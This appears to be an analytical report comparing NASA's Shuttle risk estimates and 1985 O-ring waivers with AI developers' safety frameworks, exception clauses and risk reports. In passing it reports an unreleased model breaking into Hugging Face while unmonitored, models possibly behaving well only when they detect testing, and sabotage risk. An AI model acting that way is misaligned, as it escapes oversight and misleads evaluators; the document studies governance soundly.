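| NASA looking back, 2011 | First flight, 1981 | 1 in 12 |
| NASA looking back, 2011 | STS-133, 2011 | 1 in 90 |
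| Actual record | All 135 | 2 losses, or about 1 in 68 |

*Re-assessing Risk Assessment* (Westgard, 2011) quotes a newspaper report that puts the risk of loss at 1 in 9 for each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 for each of the next 16, slightly different from the 2011 study's figures. If the newspaper's figures are right, NASA had only about a 7 percent chance of completing the 24 flights before Challenger's last without a loss. Either NASA was lucky or the later estimate is somewhat too high.

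Benjamin and colleagues estimate that a detailed assessment in January 1986 would have shown only about a fifth of the real risk of Challenger's last flight, mainly because nobody yet understood the dangers that the two accidents revealed. With the real risk at 1 in 10, such an assessment would have given about 1 in 50, which is far too low but still 2,000 times the managers' figure.

Risk estimates for other technologies have also been too low. The first full assessment of nuclear reactors predicted one core meltdown per 20,000 years of reactor operation, but the actual rate has been about one per 5,000 years. Among rockets, the gap between actual risk and the risk from known dangers was largest for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz family, which was built in a great hurry. Its early risk was about ten times what the known dangers could explain. There was almost no gap for the American Delta,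 which was based on an earlier rocket whose unreliable parts engineers had replaced.

### Wording and evidence in AI release documents

AI developers publish many numbers, but these mostly measure what a model can do. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, Anthropic reports no sustained doubling of its pace of development that it could attribute to AI, and it places the model in a capability tier for biological and chemical weapons. Neither is an estimate of how likely the model is to contribute to a disaster.

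Anthropic's wording comes closer to a probability when it rates the risk from misalignment, in which a model acts on aims its developers did not intend. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, describes the risk of catastrophic harm as "low rather than very low". The company attributes the change to greater uncertainty after recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity tests. The card for Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, also calls the risk "low".

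The evidence is in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. Part of its argument is that severe misalignment that runs all through a model, and that nobody has noticed, is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence lead to this:

- Experience with earlier Anthropic models suggests that such misalignment is "unlikely".
- Experience with training processes deliberately designed to be adversarial suggests that it is "somewhat unlikely".
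- The training that these particular models received was "somewhat unlikely" to produce it.
- Anthropic's assessment of the models' alignment makes it "unlikely".

Four lines of evidence could justify a stronger conclusion than any one of them if they are independent, but the same problem might undermine several at once, as cold did with the two O-rings. A model that can tell when it is being tested might behave well in the tests that support more than one of these claims, and Anthropic lists as a limitation that this awareness may be more common than it believes. Putting numbers on the four claims would not remove the problem, but it would require a judgment about how far the evidence overlaps, which readers could then dispute.

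In its Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, OpenAI writes that "we estimate the severity and probability of harm" for three categories: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; and loss of control. But the framework gives no probability for any of them. Its figures of 50 deaths and $1 billion define how bad a harm must be to count, and its tiers describe what a model can do. OpenAI also promises "appropriate safety margins" without giving their size. Its one example of such a margin is treating a model as having crossed a capability threshold when staff can't rule that out.

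OpenAI documents its assessments in a separate report on each model and publishes details in system cards or elsewhere. These documents could include probabilities, but the framework does not commit the company to publishing them. The tests and expert advice behind a tier can show that a model is able to help with an attack. Calculating a probability of harm also requires estimates of how many people would try, how often the safeguards would stop them, and how often an attempt would succeed.

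### Attempts to put numbers on AI risk

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* proposes starting from a risk tolerance, a level of risk that a developer commits not to exceed. Ideally, the tolerance would combine probability and severity over a period of time. Where severity is hard to measure, a developer could instead limit the probability of a particular scenario. The paper's example is a limit of 10 percent a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

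That is only an illustration, but it would be a very lax rule. Over ten years, it would allow about a 65 percent chance of at least one such event. By comparison, the FAA limits catastrophic failures in aviation to less than one per billion flight hours, or about one per 114,000 years of continuous flying. The paper argues that regulators should set the tolerance for AI, as they do in aviation, and do so through a democratic process. When the paper appeared in February 2025, no AI developer had explicitly set a tolerance in this form, so companies were setting it implicitly through their choice of safeguards.

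The next step is to turn the tolerance into quantities that staff can measure. One threshold applies to signs of danger, such as a model's score on a set of hacking tasks, and another to the strength of the safeguards, such as how often containment works. Once a developer has fixed the tolerance and the danger score, the minimum strength of the safeguards follows. If the safeguards can't reach it, development stops until they can. Linking a test score to events in the world is the hard part, and the paper suggests asking experts to do it. A developer might ask them which hacking task a model would have to complete before a criminal group's chance of getting malicious software into a large American company rose by ten percentage points.

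*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) sets out a way to estimate AI risk in numbers, and *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to cyberattacks. The researchers break each scenario into the number of attackers, how often each attacks, the chance that an attack succeeds, and the damage it does. They first use intelligence on real threats and past cases to estimate these factors for attackers who make little or no use of AI. Then they estimate how each factor would change if the attackers used a model with a given test score.

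In a made-up case, 20 groups each launch five attacks a year, one attack in ten succeeds, and each success costs $2 million, so the expected damage is $20 million a year. If AI raises the number of attacks to eight per group and the success rate to 15 percent, the expected damage rises to $48 million. Because the four estimates are multiplied together, the total is 16 times too high if each estimate is twice as high as it should be.

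The researchers therefore ask for ranges. Nine cybersecurity experts took part in a Delphi study, in which participants give estimates, see what the others think, and revise. A Monte Carlo simulation then draws random values from the ranges many times to produce a range for the total. Language models also supplied some of the estimates, which one expert checked for implausible values. With so few people involved, the final range mostly reflects what those experts believe, and a danger that none of them thought of would not widen it.

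### Whether AI developers should publish probabilities

Giving numbers lets people see how much their risk estimates differ. NASA's managers and engineers might all have called the Shuttle's risk "acceptable" without noticing that some meant 1 in 100 and others 1 in 100,000. People can also check a number against events. One accident in 25 flights was strong evidence against the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000, but a developer that calls a risk "low" can keep doing so after an accident, because unlikely events sometimes happen.

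The main objection to numerical probabilities is that little evidence would support them. Ullian had nearly 2,900 rocket flights to count, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes. People who misuse a model look for ways around its safeguards, and a misaligned model might too, a problem that rocket joints don't pose. The models also change quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026, Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), two further upgrades on 9 November. None of them will build up a record like the Shuttle's 135 flights before a successor replaces it. People might therefore trust a figure such as 1 in 10,000 more than the evidence justifies, as happened with NASA's 1 in 100,000.

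This objection is stronger for some risks than for others. Criminals already attack computer networks often, so researchers can use real cases to estimate how much AI adds to the risk. Attacks with biological weapons are much rarer, and catastrophic misalignment has no comparable history. A developer could reasonably publish a probability range for cyberattacks but give only a rough order of magnitude for misalignment, or explain why it can't give even that. It could also state what range it means by "low", which would commit it to a specific claim without implying that it had measured the risk.

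A risk estimate has to be published with its evidence, whether it is given in words or numbers. The Air Force could see that NASA had changed the booster figure because the study contained both the failure data and the number that replaced it. If the study had given only the 1 in 1,000 figure, readers might have mistaken it for a measurement.

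## The 1985 booster launch constraint and its six waivers

In June 1985 Thiokol found booster damage far beyond the maximum engineers had predicted. Marshall responded with a launch constraint, but waived it for each of the next six flights. Before the seventh, which was Challenger's last, staff mistakenly closed the entry tracking the problem.

### The damage on flight 51-B

Flight 51-B lifted off on 29 April 1985 and returned safely. On 25 June Thiokol inspected the joint between the left booster's motor case and its nozzle. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, hot gas had eroded the primary O-ring by 0.171 inches (4.3 mm), more than half its thickness, and the secondary by 0.032 inches (0.8 mm). The primary ring's erosion was more than twice the maximum projected at a Marshall review in February (0.070 inches), and the secondary's was eight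 times the projected maximum (0.004 inches).

The secondary ring held, but it was the first to erode in flight. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster project manager, told the Presidential Commission on 2 May 1986 that "we certainly did not understand" this erosion. Most earlier erosion had come from jets of gas striking a ring that had already sealed. On 51-B the primary ring never sealed, and gas burned it all the way round. Mulloy argued that the prediction had been correct for a ring that sealed. That is true, but nobody had predicted that a ring would fail to seal.

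Thiokol and Marshall blamed the leak check. Technicians had tested this joint at 100 pounds per square inch (psi), a pressure the putty could hold even if the ring leaked. In Thiokol's bench tests, the putty never held 150 psi for the ten minutes a check lasts, so the engineers added a margin and chose 200 psi.

### Constraint, waiver, deviation and exception

Marshall set its rule for launch constraints in a memo of 15 September 1980. Every open problem rated Criticality 1, 1R, 2 or 2R counted as a constraint until engineers had either a way to stop it recurring or "sufficient rationale", such as a different configuration, to conclude that it would not occur on the vehicle about to fly.

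A waiver releases someone from a requirement that stays in force, as the 1983 waiver for the field joint did. In 1985 people at Marshall also used the word for lifting a constraint for one flight while the underlying problem stayed open. This took much less paperwork, just an initialled entry in a problem report. Lawrence Wear, who managed the booster's motor under Mulloy, used "waivers or deviations" for hardware that departed from requirements during manufacture, without distinguishing the two. An exception is an item that an organisation lists as unresolved when it certifies the rest of its work as ready for flight.

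The 2021 edition of NASA's requirements for managing space flight programs distinguishes waivers from deviations by timing. A deviation is a documented release from a requirement before it comes under formal change control at the level that must carry it out. A waiver is a release granted after that point. Marshall's decisions in 1985 were closer to waivers in this sense, since the constraint was already in force when managers lifted it.

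### Who could lift the constraint

Marshall's problem-tracking system lists the constraint under 10 July 1985. Mulloy testified that he had decided to impose it. When the chairman, William Rogers, asked who could waive it, Mulloy said, "I do." Rogers replied, "you put it on and you take it off", and Mulloy agreed.

In practice, Wear used Mulloy's readiness review to present the case for flying. A representative of Marshall's quality staff checked that the review had dealt with the problem, and then Wear or his engineering chief, Jim Thomas, initialled the entry. If Wear had refused, the question would have gone to Mulloy's board.

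The copy that Marshall gave the Commission also has a handwritten note on its last page, "constraint can be lifted by project manager". It was printed on 26 February 1986, so someone probably added the note after the accident, which makes it weak evidence of what people understood in 1985. Mulloy's testimony agrees with the note, but Michael Weeks, a senior headquarters official, told the Commission that a launch constraint was "a Level 1 item".

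Wear said he had never refused to waive a constraint. Mulloy gave one example of a refusal. After severe nozzle erosion on STS-8 in 1983, some people wanted to fly STS-9 with its existing nozzles. Mulloy refused, and NASA rolled the Shuttle back from the launch pad and replaced a booster segment, which delayed the flight by about two months. So Marshall was able to stop a launch over a booster problem, but it did not do so after 51-B.

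### The six flights

The tracking record has an entry lifting the constraint for each flight from 51-F to 61-C. The Commission's table of O-ring damage shows what inspectors later found in the nozzle joints:

| Flight | Launch | Nozzle-joint damage found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 51-F | 29 July 1985 | Signs of heat on one primary ring |
| 51-I | 27 August 1985 | One primary ring eroded in two places |
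| 51-J | 3 October 1985 | None |
| 61-A | 30 October 1985 | One primary ring eroded |
| 61-B | 26 November 1985 | Both primary rings eroded; gas got past one |
| 61-C | 12 January 1986 | One primary ring eroded; gas got past the other |

The entry for 51-F concludes that the problem is "not considered a constraint" and gives three reasons:

- A leak check at 100 psi confirmed that the secondary ring was seated.
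- Nozzle O-rings had survived erosion 0.125 inches deep in small-scale tests with hot gas.
- A mathematical model put the worst possible erosion of the secondary ring at 0.075 inches, and 51-B had shown only 0.032.

When Rogers suggested that Marshall had only waived the problem, Mulloy cited this entry as an example. He said that the whole document contained similar reasoning, and that before each flight his staff had checked whether newly recovered boosters gave any reason to change it. He added that technicians now tested the nozzle joint at 200 psi and so would catch a bad primary ring, an argument he called a substantial part of the case.

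The 1980 memo required reasons to believe the problem would not occur. Of all these arguments, only the 200 psi check was such a reason. The erosion figures instead supported the claim that the joint would survive if the problem did occur.

Both claims were weaker than the entry suggests. Technicians had already used the higher pressure on four nozzle joints when Marshall presented it to headquarters as a remedy, and all four had eroded. In Mulloy's favour, a chart NASA prepared for the hearings shows primary-ring erosion in 16 of 57 nozzle joints but secondary-ring erosion in only one, on 51-B. The new check may well have prevented a repeat of the 51-B failure while making primary-ring erosion more common.

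The model was less reliable than Mulloy thought. He learned only at the hearing, from Feynman, that some of the measurements behind it were twice the value it gave. An error that large would raise the worst-case erosion from 0.075 inches to 0.150, more than the rings had survived in tests.

### No constraint on the field joint

The constraint covered the nozzle joint, but the joint that failed on Challenger was a field joint. Marshall had opened a problem report on field-joint erosion in February 1984, after flight 41-B, but the report listed launch constraints as "none".

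This appears to conflict with the 1980 memo. The field joint was Criticality 1 and its erosion problem was still open, so the problem should have been a constraint unless engineers had grounds to think the erosion would not happen again. According to an entry from March 1984, it might happen again, with a worst case of 0.090 inches. The entry cited a laboratory test in which a ring had sealed with 0.095 inches of simulated erosion, and its conclusion was that the problem was "not a constraint to future launches".

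Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked Mulloy why he had not put a constraint on the field joint at the same time. He said he hadn't really thought about it, but that erosion of a secondary ring had seemed new and more serious, while Marshall had seen primary rings erode before. Ride then suggested that 51-B should have made him doubt the analysis of the field joint too. Mulloy answered that the weaker leak check had probably missed a bad ring on 51-B, and that technicians were already testing field joints at 200 psi. The Commission calculated that if erosion in a field joint exceeded its projected maximum by the same ratio as on 51-B, it would reach 0.225 inches, most of the ring's thickness, in a joint whose backup might not work.

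### The closure on 23 January 1986

Late in 1985 Marshall was pressing Thiokol to clear old problems from the tracking system. Brian Russell, a Thiokol manager, recalled a December conference call in which Marshall staff said their director of engineering wanted such problems closed, especially any open for six months or more. Russell wrote a memo with 17 reasons for closing the O-ring problems, and his superior Allan McDonald sent Marshall the request on 10 December. Rogers later asked Russell why he had wanted to close a problem that he was still trying to fix, and Russell answered that he had been asked to do it.

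Thiokol's engineers meant to keep working on the problem. They had a task force on the seals and reported on them at readiness reviews, so they thought the tracking system duplicated this work. Mulloy and Wear disagreed because they valued the system as a second check, independent of the project's own managers. They decided to keep the problem open, but Wear never answered McDonald's letter.

The staff who ran the system processed the request anyway. On 23 January 1986, five days before Challenger's launch, they recorded that the problem "is considered closed", citing Thiokol's plan for improving the seals and a letter giving its reasons. No project manager initialled the entry, and the status line on the report still read "open". Because the problem counted as closed in the system, the quality staff did not raise it in Challenger's readiness reviews.

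Mulloy told the Commission that he still considered the constraint in force and had in effect waived it for Challenger, but there is no record of such a waiver. The mistake may not have changed the outcome. Marshall had already waived the constraint six times, and Mulloy said that knowing of the mistake would not have changed what he did the night before the launch. Nobody had corrected the entry by the time of the hearing, more than three months after the accident.

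### What Levels I and II knew

NASA's problem-reporting rules (JSC 08126A, paragraph 3.2d) required project offices to tell Level II about launch constraints. The Commission found that Marshall had told neither Level II nor Level I. Weeks had gone to Utah because of the damage on 51-B and knew about the damage in some detail, but he testified that he did not know there was a constraint. Russell, McDonald and their colleague Robert Ebeling also said they had not realised there was a formal constraint, although letters from Thiokol cited the number of the report that contained it.

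Level II also no longer received the routine reports in which it might have noticed the constraint. Before 1983, the project offices had to report to Level II all problems, trends and closures involving flight-critical hardware. On 7 March 1983, the program office limited this to problems with hardware that projects shared or with the physical connections between their parts. Martin Raines, the safety director at Johnson Space Center, had submitted the change, and an official signed it on behalf of Glynn Lunney, then the program manager. Raines said after the accident that the old requirements had not been productive once the Shuttle was flying operationally. Lunney did not recall any decision to report less.

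As a result, Level II's managers received none of the monthly lists of open problems that Marshall issued in 1984 and 1985. One copy went to an engineer in Johnson's flight control division. A safety contractor at Johnson received statistics on the problems but no descriptions of them.

The 1983 change does not excuse Marshall's silence about the constraint, because paragraph 3.2d covered constraints specifically. But Level II, on the advice of its own safety director, had given up its main chance of noticing that a project office had broken that rule.

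### Three readings of the waivers

The Commission saw the waivers as part of a failure to report and to act. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, the Commission concluded that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew, or should have known, that the joints were hazardous and failed to tell senior Shuttle officials. The evidence that they failed to report the constraint itself is strong, because the Commission found no mention of it or its waivers in the briefing papers for any readiness review.

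Mulloy's defence was that he had hidden nothing. When asked whom he had told about the O-ring problem, he answered, "Everyone, sir." Later in the same hearing, Ride asked whether he had ever mentioned at the higher reviews that he had waived a launch constraint, and he said he had not. The answers are compatible, because he could have told everyone about the damage without mentioning that it was formally a launch constraint.

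His claim about the damage was reasonable, though "everyone" was too strong. The Level I review for 51-F, on 2 July 1985, discussed the failure of the primary ring on 51-B, and Jesse Moore, who chaired the final reviews, remembered hearing about erosion of both rings. But the papers for 51-F did not point out that the erosion had far exceeded the latest prediction, and the Level I review for 61-B left out the damage found after 61-A. The constraint wasn't mentioned at the 51-F review, possibly because it was dated eight days later, but that can't explain why it also went unmentioned at the reviews for the next five flights.

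The sociologist Diane Vaughan argued that Marshall's managers were following procedure when they lifted constraints, and that the procedure itself made the risk seem normal. Her first claim is only partly right. The managers had the authority they claimed, reviewed the problem before each of the six flights and left a record. But they applied a looser test than the one in the 1980 memo, and they broke the rule on telling Level II.

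The second half of her argument fits the documents very well. To Mulloy, a constraint meant checking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base" and whether the old analysis still held. Every flight that came back damaged added to that experience, so the next flight with similar damage would pass. Marshall's projected maximum for the secondary ring also rose from 0.004 inches in February 1985 to 0.075 inches in July, almost 19 times as much, because engineers had extended the model to cover a primary ring that never sealed. Managers accepted the new figure, and none of this required anyone to conceal anything.

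Vaughan's account therefore explains why Marshall kept lifting the constraint better than the Commission's does. It is less clear whether reporting the constraint would have stopped the flights. Weeks already knew about the erosion. He was not satisfied by a briefing in August 1985 and took his doubts to George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, who reassured him. A report of the formal constraint might have forced Weeks and Moore to decide for themselves instead of relying on Marshall's decision, but they might well have accepted the same arguments.

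### The five questions applied

| Question | The six waived flights | Challenger's last flight |
|---|---|---|
| Did its authors write it before the decision? | Apparently, in a separate entry for each flight | They entered a closure five days before, but no waiver |
| Does it name the requirement that someone set aside? | Yes, the constraint and the flight | No |
| Does it name who accepted the risk, and why? | It has reasons, and initials from Wear's office | No |
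| Did it reach the person who decided? | It reached Mulloy, but not Levels I and II | No; Mulloy did not know about the closure |
| Can an outsider obtain it? | Yes, since the investigation | Yes, since the investigation |

The Commission's investigators found the tracking record only after their public hearings, through a reference in an internal Thiokol report. The Commission then reproduced the record among the exhibits to its hearings, so anyone can now read it.

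The answer to the third question is weaker than it looks, because the list of people responsible for the report includes Wear but not Mulloy, and Wear and Thomas initialed the entries. Someone with only this record would conclude that Wear's office had accepted the risk. Mulloy's authority over the constraint became clear from his testimony and an unsigned handwritten note.

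## Exception clauses in AI safety frameworks

Marshall's managers lifted the 1985 launch constraint six times without changing the rule behind it, so investigators could later compare the rule with what the managers had done. AI developers can depart from their safety frameworks too, but usually in ways that make this comparison harder. There are four main routes:

- waiving a rule for one model while the rule stays in force, as NASA did for single flights
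- relaxing a rule because a competitor has released something dangerous
- interpreting a rule or a capability threshold so that the model does not breach it
- amending the rule before it applies to the model

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy have no procedure for granting a NASA-style waiver, and neither company seems to have published such a waiver. In practice, the companies rely on competitor clauses and on interpreting or amending their frameworks.

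### OpenAI's competitor clause

The Preparedness Framework of April 2025 deals with competitors under the heading of marginal risk, meaning the risk that one developer adds to what others have already created. OpenAI reasons that if another company releases a system with High or Critical capability and weak safeguards, the world becomes more dangerous and OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve less. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires in that area of capability, on three conditions:

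1. OpenAI assesses that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
2. It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
3. It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and shares information to support that claim.

The duty to tell the public is a strength, since Marshall had no such duty when it lifted the constraint. The limits on the adjustment are looser than they look. The more dangerous the competitor's model is, the easier it is to argue that OpenAI's change adds little to the overall risk. OpenAI must keep stronger safeguards than the competitor, but this sets a minimum just above those of a less careful company, which may be far below what OpenAI previously thought necessary. The clause also has no end date and does not require OpenAI to restore its old safeguards if the competitor improves.

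A competitor's behaviour can affect a release even when OpenAI does not invoke this clause. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers the baseline risk from other companies' models, among other factors, when it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI would have to announce that it had lowered the safeguards it requires, but apparently would not have to announce that the group had found existing safeguards sufficient partly because a similar model was already on the market.

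There seems to be no public case of OpenAI using the competitor clause, and its posts about Astra in August and September 2026 do not mention it.

### Interpreting the halt rule for Astra

In August 2026, OpenAI continued some work on Astra despite its rule to halt development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. Its 7 August announcement listed steps the company had taken "so that further development of this model happens safely and securely". Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, but the rule calls for a halt, which is a stronger measure than a slowdown.

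OpenAI could defend this in at least two ways. The first is that it had not yet concluded that Astra was Critical, only that it might be. This defence is awkward, because OpenAI's stated practice is to treat a model that might be Critical as over the threshold. A better defence is that the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" adequate safeguards, which it may have done almost at once. But the halt rule would then be very weak, since OpenAI could resume work as soon as it had a list of controls. Safety during development would depend mostly on the separate requirement for safeguards that sufficiently minimize the risk.

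The August and September posts do not explain which interpretation OpenAI used. A waiver would have required someone to write down that the rule called for a halt, that some work was continuing, and why this was acceptable. OpenAI disclosed the first two in separate documents, so readers have to connect them and guess at the reason.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release on 3 September, two days after the company declared it Critical. The promised update to the framework, which Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) describes as a rewrite, was apparently unfinished on 28 September, when OpenAI was still "working on a framework" for its newer practices. If the new text replaces the halt with something closer to what OpenAI did with Astra, readers will need the April 2025 version and the posts from August to see the conflict.

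Vague standards leave more room for interpretation. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) announced "stronger requirements" for what it means to sufficiently minimize risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the blog ailabwatch, called the new version clearly better than the old one but objected that its sections on safeguards generally give no level of assurance, so it "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism is largely right. The framework asks staff to set an efficacy threshold for each safeguard but does not state what those thresholds must be.

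Some safety gaps never become exceptions because no rule covers them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not monitoring the unreleased model that broke into Hugging Face. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Because monitoring did not yet cover all work of this kind, nobody had to request or approve an exception.

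### Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic has revised its Responsible Scaling Policy eight times since 2023. The early versions centred on AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards that became stricter as models became more capable.

| Version | Effective | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Introduces the levels and a commitment to pause if the safeguards are not ready |
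| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Keeps the commitment, but makes the rules for tests and safeguards less specific |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Adds and splits thresholds; drops a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Narrows the range of insiders that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry |
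| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarifies the threshold for automated AI research and Anthropic's freedom to pause |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Lets the Long-Term Benefit Trust request an outside review |
| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revises the threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Revises the AI research threshold again and changes who sees unredacted reports |

The most important change is to the commitment to pause. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described a public commitment "not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risk acceptable. But a footnote in version 2 already allowed Anthropic to lower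 its required safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold without equivalent protection.

Version 3.0 dropped the general commitment. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what others do from what it thinks every developer should do. Anthropic says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen".

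Anthropic removed a promise to pause before the promise had ever required a pause, so there is no broken promise to investigate. The policy's introduction openly describes the change as a departure from the previous version.

### When Anthropic would still delay

An appendix to the policy contains commitments that depend on competitors. Two of these commitments could require a delay, and both apply to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research.

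If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will delay as needed until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models can make a strong safety case, it will delay until its own protections are at least as good. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard at reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but will not necessarily delay anything.

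Anthropic commits to delay only if its competitors behave well or are far behind. This leaves out the situation people worry about most, in which several companies are close together and at least one has poor safeguards. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in that situation but does not promise to. OpenAI's clause is almost the reverse, since its requirement applies by default and OpenAI may relax it if a competitor behaves badly.

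OpenAI has to announce an adjustment, while Anthropic could continue in a close race without making an exception. Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. If it justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors while the industry's overall risk is high, the report must compare its models and safeguards with theirs and show how this affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. This explanation would be fuller than the one OpenAI's clause requires, although Anthropic may redact parts of the public version.

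Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether a competitor scenario applies. OpenAI has the same problem, because it would have to confirm "rigorously" what a secretive company had done to protect its models.

### Narrower thresholds and security standards

A small amendment can matter as much as a rewrite if it comes shortly before a release. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic changed a footnote to its ASL-3 Security Standard, which is meant to protect a model's weights from theft. The standard had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the attackers it had to stop. The amendment extended that exclusion to all sophisticated insiders and to insiders working under pressure from a state. Eight days later Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3 protections.

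Anthropic explained the amendment by saying that, for biological and similar weapons, it was mainly worried about many people getting access to an unguarded model. It thought a universal jailbreak (a trick that defeats the safeguards on almost any request) was a more likely route to this than theft by one of the few employees able to steal the weights. This is plausible, and the new standard may well have been the right one. But the changelog does not show whether Anthropic's security would have met the old standard on the day Opus 4 came out. If it would not have, a waiver would have recorded a known weakness in the model's protection, whereas the amendment recorded only a change of definition.

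Anthropic's July 2026 revision concerned its threshold for automated AI research. It addressed a case in which AI tools speed up research dramatically but other factors slow it down, so that overall progress stays constant. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because the trend might continue. The same threshold determines when the company's strongest commitments to delay apply.

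Anthropic has also had to interpret thresholds without changing them. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross its AI research threshold, then called AI R&D-4. Anthropic (2026) explains that ruling this out was becoming difficult and required "assessments that are more subjective than we would like". It therefore published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage the company's work, similar to the safety argument that crossing the threshold would have required. Publishing such a report in a doubtful case is better than silence, because outsiders can examine the argument even if they disagree about the threshold.

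### Reporting and disclosing lapses

When it introduced version 2.0 in October 2024, Anthropic disclosed four ways in which it had fallen short of the first version:

- It finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of a model's autonomy, although the policy could be read as requiring an amendment first.
- Some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try several times.
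- In one area, the tests were not designed to establish a safety buffer covering a sixfold increase in scale.

Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk, which seems reasonable for the missed deadline at least. It also relaxed the rules on the deadline and the buffer. It extended the deadline to six months, because rushed tests had been getting in the way of better ones, and replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates. Without the disclosure, a reader of version 2.0 would have had no reason to suspect a problem with either.

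The list names the requirements and gives reasons, as a Shuttle waiver does. But it doesn't name anyone who approved the departures, and Anthropic published it afterwards, so readers cannot tell from it whether staff knowingly accepted the risk at the time or noticed the problem later.

Anthropic's current policy lets employees report possible violations anonymously. At least one recipient must be an executive who does not work under the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy. Anthropic documents each report and its findings, and updates the board every quarter. If it confirms a violation that involves a material safety risk, it must promptly tell the board, but the policy says only that it "may" tell the public.

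The Risk Reports could be more useful to outsiders because they must describe noteworthy cases in which Anthropic's safeguards differed, even temporarily, from those in the previous report, and how this affected the level of risk. These descriptions are the closest either company comes to a running list of exceptions, but Anthropic decides which cases are noteworthy, and the public might not learn of them until months later.

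OpenAI's employees can also raise concerns about violations of its framework. The company promises to investigate these concerns and correct any violations it confirms, but the framework doesn't commit it to publishing the findings.

### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

Google DeepMind warned in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. This exception is broader than OpenAI's because it covers the whole framework and has no list of conditions.

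Meta's framework, from the same month, used thresholds based on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. These thresholds therefore depend partly on what competitors have released. If another company has already released an equally dangerous model, Meta's may no longer meet the threshold, even though Meta hasn't relaxed any rule.

Microsoft committed to pausing if it found a risk that it could not sufficiently mitigate, a commitment that depends heavily on how "sufficiently" is interpreted. xAI's framework of August 2025 was more precise in places because it set numerical pass marks, such as a model answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted requests. However, the result depends on which requests the company tests.

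These provisions may have changed by December 2026, since METR lists periodic updates among the common elements of developers' policies. There appears to be no public record of any of the four companies using a waiver or competitor-based exception.

### What each route leaves on file

The table compares the Shuttle records with what outsiders can expect from each AI route. It has no column for AI waivers because none is public.

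| Field | Shuttle waiver | OpenAI's competitor clause | Interpretation, as with Astra | Amendment, as at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Named, such as paragraph 2.8 | The area of capability | Readers must find it themselves | Old and new versions of the policy |
| Item | Named part, such as the field joint | No model required | Astra | No model required |
| Period covered | One flight at a time for the 1985 constraint | No limit required | Unclear | From the effective date onwards |
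| Reason | Written rationale | The competitor's release and OpenAI's assessment | Partial | Usually given, in varying detail |
| Approver | Signature or initials | No name required | No name in the posts | Board, on a proposal from the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Who is told | People on the distribution list | The public | The public, if the company chooses | The public, by the effective date |

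The AI exception routes are more visible to the public than NASA's. Nobody outside the Shuttle program could have read the field joint's waiver in 1983, whereas anyone can read Anthropic's amendments by the day they take effect. But the AI routes are worse at linking a rule to whatever failed to meet it, which is the information an investigator would want most.

If a developer amends its framework so that a model that would have broken the old rule meets the new one, there is no deviation to record, and the developer can truthfully report in the model's system card that it complies. NASA could also change its requirements this way. After the program office cut back Level II's problem reports in 1983, the absence of the dropped reports was no longer a violation.

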